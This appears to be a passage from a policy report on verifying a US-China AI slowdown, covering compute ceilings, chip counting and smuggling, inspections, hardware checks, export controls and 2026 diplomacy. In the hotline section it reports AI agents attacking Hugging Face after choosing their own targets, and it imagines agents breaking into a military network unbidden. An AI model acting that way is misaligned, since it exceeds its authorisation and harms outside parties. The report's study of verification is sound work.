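A ceiling on training compute would restrict capability less each year as algorithms improve. The Institute for Progress says training efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year. The table shows how the requirements of a run that needs 10²⁷ operations when the agreement begins would fall if efficiency rose exactly tenfold a year. It assumes that each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling.

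| Years after signing | Operations needed | Chips needed for 100 days | Share of China's 2025 stock | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 15% | 400 megawatts |
| 1 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 1.5% | 40 megawatts |
| 2 | 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 0.15% | 4 megawatts |

A 400-megawatt data center is hard to hide from satellites, but a 4-megawatt one could be inside an ordinary industrial building. To keep capability from rising, the two governments would have to cut the ceiling tenfold every year and find smaller and smaller groups of chips.

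The tenfold rate describes research at full speed. Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so an agreement that limited their experiments would probably slow these improvements too. But a deal that limited only the size of the final training run would not restrict these experiments. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a June 2026 proposal for checking AI agreements, argues that totals such as training compute would not be enough to prevent secret development, and that inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing.

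### Counting the chips

Governments could start counting chips with methods they already have. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes requiring the few companies that make AI chips to hand over detailed production and sales records. Inspectors would compare those records with the chips they found in declared data centers, and use satellite images and electricity data to look for undeclared ones. The Institute for Progress wants American intelligence agencies to build up the same ability with infrared sensing, human sources and supply-chain information, whether or not China agrees to any deal.

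This works much better for future chips than for those already in China. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million chips have been smuggled in. The low estimate would be enough for one run of 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, and the difference between the two estimates would be enough for four more. *Geopolitics of AI*, a separate Epoch AI analysis, reports that China's customs data show $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

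Estimating how many chips China has from how much AI it uses does not settle the question, because the result depends on what share of the chips is working at any moment. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* assumes about 20%. Changing that by one percentage point moves the estimate by about 186,000 chips, nearly two-thirds of the number in the example.

An agreement could require China to declare its whole stock of chips, including smuggled ones. Beijing might hesitate, since that would identify chips Washington considers illegal. An amnesty for declared chips would help, but American officials would have to forgive smuggling they have spent years trying to stop. They would also have reason to doubt the declaration. *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia* (Ilie, 2026) cites an American newspaper report that China's spy agency has been running a secret campaign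 to help Chinese companies get advanced chips.

### Seeing what the chips are doing

AI Frontiers argues that two governments with enough political will could verify a slowdown without any new technology. It proposes whole-lab inspection, in which inspectors from the United States and China would work inside each other's frontier AI companies. They could question employees, examine equipment, and read internal messages, code and records of chip use. Companies already keep most of these records. The outside evaluators whom Amodei wants in American companies would have similar access, but they would not work for a rival government.

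Whole-lab inspection can reveal too much, a problem Coe and Vaynman also found in arms control. AI Frontiers replies that inspection would not change much, because governments can already steal most of the secrets it would reveal. But stealing secrets takes effort and can fail, whereas an inspector with access to a company's code could read them directly. The country that is ahead also has more secrets worth taking, so if Anthropic's preferred policies gave the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months, it would have more to lose from whole-lab inspection than it does today.

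Other methods would reveal less, but most still need work. The Institute for Progress describes power meters that would help distinguish training from serving customers, because the two use electricity in different patterns. Early evidence suggests that this is easy when nobody tries to disguise the work, but it is still unclear whether it would catch a determined cheater.

#### Spot checks and digital fingerprints

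Inspectors could also repeat a small, random sample of a data center's jobs and see whether the results matched what the operator had reported. If they repeat a fraction *q* of all jobs, and a cheater reports *n* of them falsely, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If inspectors repeat 1% of jobs and a forbidden project requires 300 false reports, they have a 95% chance of catching it. That figure assumes that the operator cannot predict which jobs will be repeated and that every job appears in the records. Inspectors would miss a data center they do not know about, so spot checks also depend on a good count of the chips.

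*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to detect falsified records. Devices on every cable into or out of a data center would compute hashes of the data passing through, short codes that change if the data is altered. The auditor would receive only the hashes, but could later pick one and ask the operator to send the original data to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to the other government. An operator who had broken the rules could not substitute harmless data, because its hash would not match.

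#### Reports from inside the chip

Chips could also report how they are used. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could show how much compute, what data and which training techniques a developer had used, without revealing the model. They could report how they were connected too, which matters because training a frontier model takes very fast links between large numbers of chips. A group of chips without such links would be much less suitable.

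Some chips can already confirm facts about the code they are running, but the Institute for Progress says chipmakers would have to improve this feature a great deal. It also says that barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification of AI, even by optimistic measures. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the group's proposal for a US-China deal, says the technology would take one to two years to develop. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, is hopeful about verifying large-scale computing but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. A pacing deal might therefore do little about the AI-driven drones in Amodei's September essay.

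Employees can report what instruments miss, such as a secret project or a false set of records. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. Protection would be much harder to guarantee if the government had ordered the violation, and an American engineer who reported a secret military program would face prosecution. Even so, insiders have exposed serious cheating before. Western governments did not know how large the Soviet biological weapons program was until a defector told them.

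Some Chinese scholars are working on these questions with Western colleagues. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries could turn broad commitments into claims that each can check, and how to develop tools that both would trust. Jeffrey Ding, the critic of Anthropic's May paper, is a coauthor. He and his coauthors say the methods vary in maturity and still need to be tested and discussed with officials and companies. Their paper is evidence that Chinese experts will discuss verification while the chip controls are in force, though it does not commit their government to anything.

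### How export controls help

Export controls make it easier to count AI chips because they keep production limited to a few producers. The Institute for Progress estimates that controls on chipmaking equipment have given the United States a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power. If the controls worked fully, American companies would sell virtually all the world's AI chips. The US government could then keep a registry of who owned them, and a verification system could start from that registry.

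Controls also give inspectors reason to expect that a cheater could not quickly replace chips lost in a crackdown. They give Washington something to trade as well, since it could offer licenses for chips that report their own location, a feature Congress may require to prevent smuggling. Many American analysts oppose exchanging "chips for safety", partly because the chips would remain in China if Beijing broke its promise. Location reports would at least help show where the chips were, though they would not bring them back.

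An American-run registry would not satisfy China, which would also want to count American chips. Chinese inspectors would need to see the sales records of Nvidia and of companies that design their own chips, such as Google. The United States could offer this access without relaxing any export controls, and doing so would show good faith better than a promise would.

### How export controls get in the way

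The same controls encourage Chinese companies to buy chips secretly. An authorized sale leaves a record, and the seller can attach conditions to it, while a smuggled chip may appear in no official record. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) finds that restricted Nvidia chips reach China by several routes despite years of controls. Better enforcement would reduce future smuggling but would not locate the chips already in China.

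Controls also give China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain. Chinese chipmakers still depend on foreign equipment, whose sellers know what they have delivered. If China learned to make that equipment itself, those sellers' records would become much less useful, and foreigners would have to rely on satellite images, spies or what Beijing told them. China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls, so the controls are only part of the cause. An accurate count will probably be harder in 2032 than in 2027, which is a reason to seek at least an exchange of declarations early, even if the two governments are far from agreeing on a slowdown.

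Separate supply chains would make reports from inside the chip harder to trust. Chinese officials would be unlikely to trust a monitoring feature designed by an American company, as would Americans with one designed by Huawei. The Institute for Progress concedes that US government involvement in developing verification tools could make other governments less confident in them. Power meters and devices that hash network traffic would partly avoid this problem because they sit outside the chips, so each side could inspect them and they would not depend on who made the chips.

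#### Which limits would freeze the lead

In its May paper, Anthropic wrote that it might be possible to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". A Chinese negotiator who had read this could reasonably become more suspicious that an American proposal to slow down was meant to make that lead permanent.

Whether China catches up under an agreement depends on what the agreement limits. Suppose China is eight months behind. If both countries accept the same ceiling on capability, American companies stop when they reach it and Chinese companies eventually catch up. If both agree to advance at half their usual speed, China never catches up, and it reaches each level 16 months after the Americans do.

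Percentage quotas would also preserve the advantage that export controls have given the United States. If the five American cloud companies kept 5% of their 14 million chips for unrestricted research, they would have 700,000, enough for two runs of 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. The same rule would leave China with 100,000, about a third of what it would need for one such run. AI Futures Project suggested these percentages for American companies, and they would have a very different effect in a treaty with China. A fixed ceiling for every training run would treat the two countries more equally, but better algorithms would weaken that limit fastest.

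### Threatening to throttle trade

In October 2026, Goldstein and Salib made the most direct proposal for using restrictions to get an agreement. They argue that China will not sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore want the United States to offer a mutual deal and be prepared to restrict trade if China refuses, so that refusing becomes less attractive.

In an earlier essay for Lawfare, they explained why losing an AI race looks so bad. The winner might gain military dominance that nobody could challenge, and the loser could face annihilation in a war with it. A government that believes this may accept a high risk of disaster to avoid losing, so offering it a safer race that it is still certain to lose will not help.

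The plan works only if Washington has something left to cut off. If it had already imposed all the restrictions Amodei asks for, it could still offer to relax them, but it would have much less to threaten. Because Trump approved H200 sales, Washington can threaten to stop them, though he did not present the sales as leverage.

The plan's greatest weakness is probably that China can make threats too. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that American AI data centers depend on Chinese factories for key components, and in autumn 2025 China showed that it was willing to restrict rare earth exports. If both governments began cutting each other's supplies, the dispute could destroy the political support a deal would need. Chinese leaders might also conclude that giving in once would invite more threats.

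#### A threat changes both sides' terms

The threat could also make Washington less generous. In the earlier example with invented payoffs, where winning the race is worth 100 and the American lead is 12 months, both countries would accept a joint slowdown that gave China between a 23% and a 46% chance of finishing ahead. Suppose the United States can restrict trade enough to extend its lead to 24 months, and expects Chinese retaliation to reduce its payoff by 10.

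China would then accept a chance as low as 8% rather than face the restrictions. But the most the United States would offer also falls, from 46% to 41%, because throttling has become a better alternative to signing. The United States still would not offer equal terms, so if Goldstein and Salib are right that China will refuse unequal ones, the threat of restrictions alone will not produce a deal.

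A greater fear of disaster would make equal terms possible even with the threat in place. If the chance of disaster in a race were 45% instead of 30%, Washington would offer China up to a 56% chance. Evidence that AI is dangerous might therefore help Goldstein and Salib's plan more than additional restrictions would.

### Slowing down at home first

AI Futures Project wants the United States to begin by pacing its own companies, partly because this would also slow China. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to distill or steal. Washington could start without China's agreement, and the auditors and measurements it developed at home would be useful in a later deal.

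The claim that China benefits a lot from copying has some support. The Institute for Progress cites an American industry estimate that effective measures against distillation could add about seven months to the US lead. The companies behind it have a commercial interest in stopping distillation, so the estimate may be too high. Astral Codex Ten describes China as a fast follower that hopes to keep its lag to one or two years by smuggling chips and taking American advances.

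But a pause would not remove the American models that already exist. Suppose China is eight months behind, American companies pause for 12 months, and Chinese developers keep learning from current American models at their usual speed until they catch up, eight months later. If they then advance at only 60% of their usual speed (an invented figure) because they have no new American models to learn from, they end the year 2.4 months ahead rather than four. Chinese developers would slow down, but mostly too late to preserve the American lead.

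Pacing would carry less risk than a complete pause, since American companies would still be improving their models. They could limit access to their best models, which would reduce copying sooner. But a government that began pacing alone would need to know how fast China was catching up, and to decide in advance when it would stop waiting. The quotas would require American companies to publish much of their safety research, which Chinese developers could use. That would be good if it made Chinese models safer, though some of the research would probably also make them more capable.

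### Plan A

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, had published *AI 2040*, a much larger proposal that it calls Plan A. It is written as a story about the future, but Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) stress in the introduction that it is a recommendation and not a prediction.

In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. They let AI advance during the early 2030s, then hold it at about the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s while researchers work on controlling more capable systems. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the agreement.

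The deal has three main parts. Companies publish all their AI research, so inspectors have few technical secrets to steal and dozens of companies around the world can catch up with the leaders. Inspectors track 98.5% of chips. Each country can destroy the other's newest computers if the agreement breaks down, so that neither expects to gain by leaving it. AI Futures Project calls this last part mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine.

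Tracking 98.5% of chips is demanding but would still leave room to cheat. On the 2025 estimates, the untracked 1.5% of China's chips would be 30,000 chips. They would need about 970 days to complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations, but only 97 days if a better algorithm could produce an equally capable model with a tenth of the calculations. The group therefore also wants to slow the discovery of better algorithms.

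The plan's critics think it does too little about discoveries that make limits on large data centers useless. In a discussion of the plan with AI Futures Project, one commenter argued that publishing all research would spread these discoveries, and that governments should restrict publication instead. A co-author of the plan replied that restricting speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. Another participant pointed out that secrecy would not solve the problem if both governments still had the algorithm, since each could run it without the other knowing. This may be the most serious difficulty for any deal based on counting chips, because once an efficient algorithm exists, neither publishing it nor hiding it makes the limit effective again.

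Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A would face political obstacles within the US. The plan has an alarmed president quickly take control of private companies and bind the country to a long international agreement, but Congress controls the money, courts protect property, states influence where companies can build, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. Rodriguez and Cox report that even Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, only a 5 to 20% chance of happening, and that one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, still sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe if it does.

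Plan A would also deliberately end the American lead by letting companies in other countries catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with similar aims, lists the loss of that lead among its drawbacks. Anthropic's policies would make this loss larger by 2029, when the United States might have a lead of one or two years to give up. They would also give China more reason both to want such a deal and to doubt that Washington would keep it.

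## The hotline, the second essay and the offer of a global pause, September to December 2026

During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States from September 23 to 25, 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a hotline for telling each other about AI incidents, but neither promised to limit anything. The agreement was much smaller than the inspections researchers were studying at the time, in which inspectors might count chips and check laboratories.

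### What Trump and Xi agreed

Economic officials from both countries met in New York before the visit. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, they discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving each other early warning of threats. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI talks as part of trade consultations. Several American analysts had wanted to keep safety talks separate from export controls, but here the officials who negotiate trade were also discussing AI safety. This makes it easier to propose exchanging one for the other, and more likely that a dispute over chips will delay safety work.

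*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' published accounts of the agreement, which are almost identical. Each mentions a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence", or SI, while China calls it AI. Trump dislikes the term AI and uses SI for the technology in general, so the American wording does not restrict the dialogue to systems far more capable than people.

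ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. An AI incident could easily become a military one. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese military network without instructions, Chinese officers could not quickly tell the accident from an attack. A prompt message from Washington might stop them from retaliating.

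*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an analysis for the American nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. It argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. A hotline may go unused for years, so it does little by itself to create that habit, and the regular dialogue may be the more useful half of the agreement.

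### What the hotline would carry

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, and that it was unclear how serious an incident had to be to trigger one.

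These gaps matter more than they would have for the 1963 hotline. Washington used that line in 1967 to explain ship movements that Moscow could already see. A government that reports an AI incident may be revealing something its rival does not know, including how capable the model is and how badly its developer lost control of it. Officials also cannot report an incident if the company hides it or fails to notice it.

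The threshold matters for incidents like the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack did little damage, so American officials could reasonably have decided that it was a domestic matter. But a swarm of American agents had chosen its own targets, and Chinese officials could reasonably have wanted to know that because the next swarm might choose Chinese ones.

Open-weight models raise a different problem. If criminals in a third country download a Chinese model, remove its safeguards and use it to attack American hospitals, the model's developer may know less about the attack than the hospitals do. A rule that each government reports on its own models therefore works best for models that a company runs on its own computers.

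As of early December, there was no public report that either government had used the hotline.

### Trump's reasons for not going further

On September 26, the day after the visit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States would not put "brakes" on AI. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes his explanation for not cooperating more closely with China: "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot." He added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Three days later he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI and that doing so would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

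These remarks are awkward for Anthropic, which argued in May that the prospects for engaging China on safety are best when the United States has a large lead. Trump believed it had one and gave that as his reason not to cooperate. Bessent had said in May that China was willing to talk because it was behind. If both men are right, a US lead makes China more willing to negotiate and the United States less willing, so a bigger lead would not necessarily make an agreement more likely.

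Trump's remarks do not prove that a smaller lead would make him cooperate. He also compared fears about AI to "hoaxes" such as climate change, and someone who thinks the danger is invented has little reason to negotiate over it, however large or small the lead is.

#### The White House accord

Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, the day of his second remark. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei was more favorable, writing that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to the outside evaluators he had proposed.

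These commitments concern how companies govern themselves, but they could still affect talks with China. In August, China had signaled that it wanted the United States to subject its own companies to outside audits first. The accord mentions audits, which is a step in that direction. But a company that breaks a voluntary promise faces no legal penalty, so the accord would offer little to Chinese officials who wanted proof that Washington could restrain its companies.

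### The November meetings

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent, speaking in New York on November 10, expected the two sides to use the new dialogue to share ways of testing advanced models before release and to keep human judgment in control of the technology. He also wanted it to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He said the dialogue would move forward when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week, their third meeting of the year.

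Bessent warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) observes that his plan included no commitment to slow AI development. The plan resembles the narrow agenda that MacCarthy and Schonander proposed for Brookings.

At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI. Xi urged the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi was thus asking for the coordination that Amodei's critics had expected him to refuse, while Trump was resisting it, even though the American lead in AI was supposed to make coordination easier.

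Xi risked little by taking this position. He knew that Trump would not accept binding rules, so he could ask for cooperation without saying which limits China would accept. If Trump had proposed a specific limit, Xi's answer would have revealed more about whether he was bluffing.

In September, the two governments scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for November. The presidents met, but by early December there was no public report that experts had held a separate round.

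### Does the hotline vindicate Anthropic's defenders?

People who think competition and cooperation are compatible can point to the order of events. By September 14, China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures over the distillation dispute, and its foreign ministry had condemned Amodei's essay. Within about a week, Chinese and American trade officials were discussing AI, and by September 25 the two countries' presidents had agreed on the hotline. The United States was restricting chip sales throughout.

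This is good evidence against the claim that China will not negotiate on AI while the controls remain in place, or after an American executive has called it a grave danger. But Beijing was negotiating with the White House, not Anthropic, and may have cared very little what Amodei thought, especially since Trump had just dismissed his plan.

The evidence is weaker for cooperation on anything harder than a hotline, which both countries could set up without giving up any chips, models or research time. Washington was also allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200, which Anthropic wants to stop. The hotline therefore shows that this much cooperation is possible under the controls in place in September 2026, but not that more is possible under the stricter controls Anthropic wants.

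It would mean more if one government used the channel to report an incident that embarrassed it. It would also be informative if China kept attending the dialogue after new restrictions. Washington issued a rule on remote access to chips in November, so later rounds may show whether China does.

### What the November essay says about China

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30. The essay is mainly about American legislation and discusses talks with China in one clause and a footnote. The clause restates the third step of his September plan, which combines coordination with China and continued export controls. In the footnote, Amodei applauds the White House for moving to establish the hotline and "to encourage further cooperation". He does not mention that Trump had said he would rather not cooperate.

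The essay also answers people who say the United States cannot adopt safety rules because of China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarizes the answer: the United States has other ways to restrain China, must weigh the danger from China against the need to be safe, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz often criticizes Anthropic but agrees with all three points. In this passage, Amodei supports three bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, that would hold China back by tightening export controls or helping to enforce them. By contrast, he encourages talks with China only in general terms.

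Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it ever lost that belief in safe development.

#### The cost of being ahead

Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei discusses what he calls the "Race to the Top", in which a careful company pulls its competitors toward safer practices. He admits there is a tension, because a leading company has more influence over the others but "being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote he says that a company can have some of this influence without being in the lead.

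He is writing about companies, but critics say much the same about countries. If Anthropic's lead pushes OpenAI to go faster, an American lead could push Chinese developers to go faster too. And if a company in second place can still spread good safety practices, the United States may not need a lead of one or two years to influence China's. Amodei could reply that companies compete for the same employees and customers, who can reward good behavior, while American and Chinese developers share fewer of either. That would explain why the race to the top might not extend to China, but it would also weaken Anthropic's claim that a large lead gives it influence over safety there.

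Mowshowitz objects to the whole strategy. He thinks that Anthropic's safety practices are still far from adequate and that spreading them therefore does not justify leading a race.

#### A delay that did not wait for China

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic did this without any promise from China in return, which is evidence against the charge that it will slow down only if China does.

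But the delay was small and was a weak test of his position on China. Six weeks is 15% to 35% of a four-to-nine-month lead. Even that share overstates what the United States gave up, because its lead depends on the best American models, and other American companies could keep training theirs. Anthropic was mostly risking its position against OpenAI and Google. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic also continued, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

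### The post of December 6

Six days after the essay, Amodei wrote on X that the American AI industry should not pause by itself, but that he would support a verifiable global pause that included China. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reported that he called the chances of China joining "very low" but added that "we should try". *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) also describes a verifiable freeze that includes China as his condition.

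According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), Amodei doubted that an agreement to pause would last, and still favored broader measures to slow AI around the world over a pause. These included national regulation, controls on chip exports and limits on distillation. The last two would slow China without its consent, so his approach was still partly a way of slowing China.

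#### Can a pause be undesirable and worth trying for?

The two statements agree about feasibility, since something with a very low chance of happening is close to infeasible. Amodei's estimate had not obviously changed in a week.

They are harder to reconcile on whether a pause would be good. In November he called pausing undesirable without making an exception for a global pause. His first reason, that authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first, does not apply to a pause that China observes and outsiders can verify. His second reason still applies, because a global pause would delay new medicines as much as an American one. His third reason fits either view, since developers who can eventually build AI safely might still need more time to learn how.

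The most natural way to reconcile the statements is to read the first as being about the pauses he thought were realistic, in which China would carry on. On this reading, he thinks the benefits of a pause could outweigh the delay to medicine, but only if China joins, so his main reason for opposing a pause is fear of China. If so, it would have been clearer to say in November that a pause was undesirable without China.

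He has promised to stop if Anthropic concludes that AI cannot be built safely, whatever China does, but he opposes a unilateral American pause because China would continue. These positions are compatible, since Anthropic could stop while the rest of the country continued. But if Anthropic reached that conclusion, it would presumably believe that its American competitors could not build AI safely either, and it would be strange for it to want them to continue because China was.

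#### How much "very low" matters

The less willing Amodei thinks China is to agree to a pause, the less he should worry about harming the chances of a deal. Suppose a global pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. A 3% chance of getting one then reduces the risk by 0.6 points on average. If export controls halved that chance, they would add only 0.3 points of risk, and might easily make up for this by giving American companies more time. If the chance is 30%, halving it would add 3 points, which is much harder to make up for. These numbers are invented, but two people who agree about the dangers of AI can disagree about provoking China because they estimate the chance of a deal differently.

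The very low estimated chance of a pause that includes China also depends on the United States, because both governments would have to agree to it. Nobody had formally offered China a pause, so its response to an offer was a guess. In November Xi was asking for coordination and Trump was refusing global rules, which suggests that Washington might be as large an obstacle as Beijing.

A pause that stopped everyone where they are would also preserve the American lead. If the restrictions Amodei wants succeeded, they would therefore make his offer less attractive to Beijing, unless Chinese companies could catch up during the pause.

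A full halt would at least be easier to verify than the slower pace Amodei prefers. His doubt that a halt would last is reasonable, but he would have to show that a more complicated agreement would last longer.

#### Replies to the offer

China responded within two days, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). A reply to Amodei could not settle whether Beijing would join a pause, because he cannot commit the United States to one. Chinese officials would be foolish to reveal their terms to a company executive whose own president opposed the idea.

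Amodei's post also rejected Lifland's proposal that the United States pause first and negotiate afterwards. As a middle course, Washington could publicly offer to pause on a particular date if China did the same and admitted inspectors. The United States would lose nothing if China refused, and the offer would reveal more about Chinese intentions than another exchange of statements. Vice President Vance's worry that China would not pause was at least a reason to make the offer, though it would have to come from the president.

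### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain may offer a way to involve China without a bilateral deal. On November 30, the day Amodei's essay came out, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that the world might be close to a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

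The United States and China both belong to the G20, so China would help write the compact from the start. It would have had to change its political system to join the coalition of democracies that Amodei proposed in June. The G20 also suits Beijing's preference for settling AI rules among many countries, and China signed the declaration at Britain's first AI summit in 2023. Bessent and Xi used similar language about human control in November, which gives British diplomats some common wording to start from.

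The section on incidents could be the most practical. The hotline connects only two governments, but a runaway swarm of agents could attack computers anywhere. A shared definition of a serious incident would help other countries and could also give Washington and Beijing the threshold that the hotline lacks.

As Burnham described the compact, none of its four subjects is a limit on how fast companies develop more capable models. Trump may also refuse to sign, since he told other leaders in Shenzhen less than two weeks earlier that he opposed global rules. Britain could weaken the text until he accepted it, or go ahead with China and other countries but without the United States.
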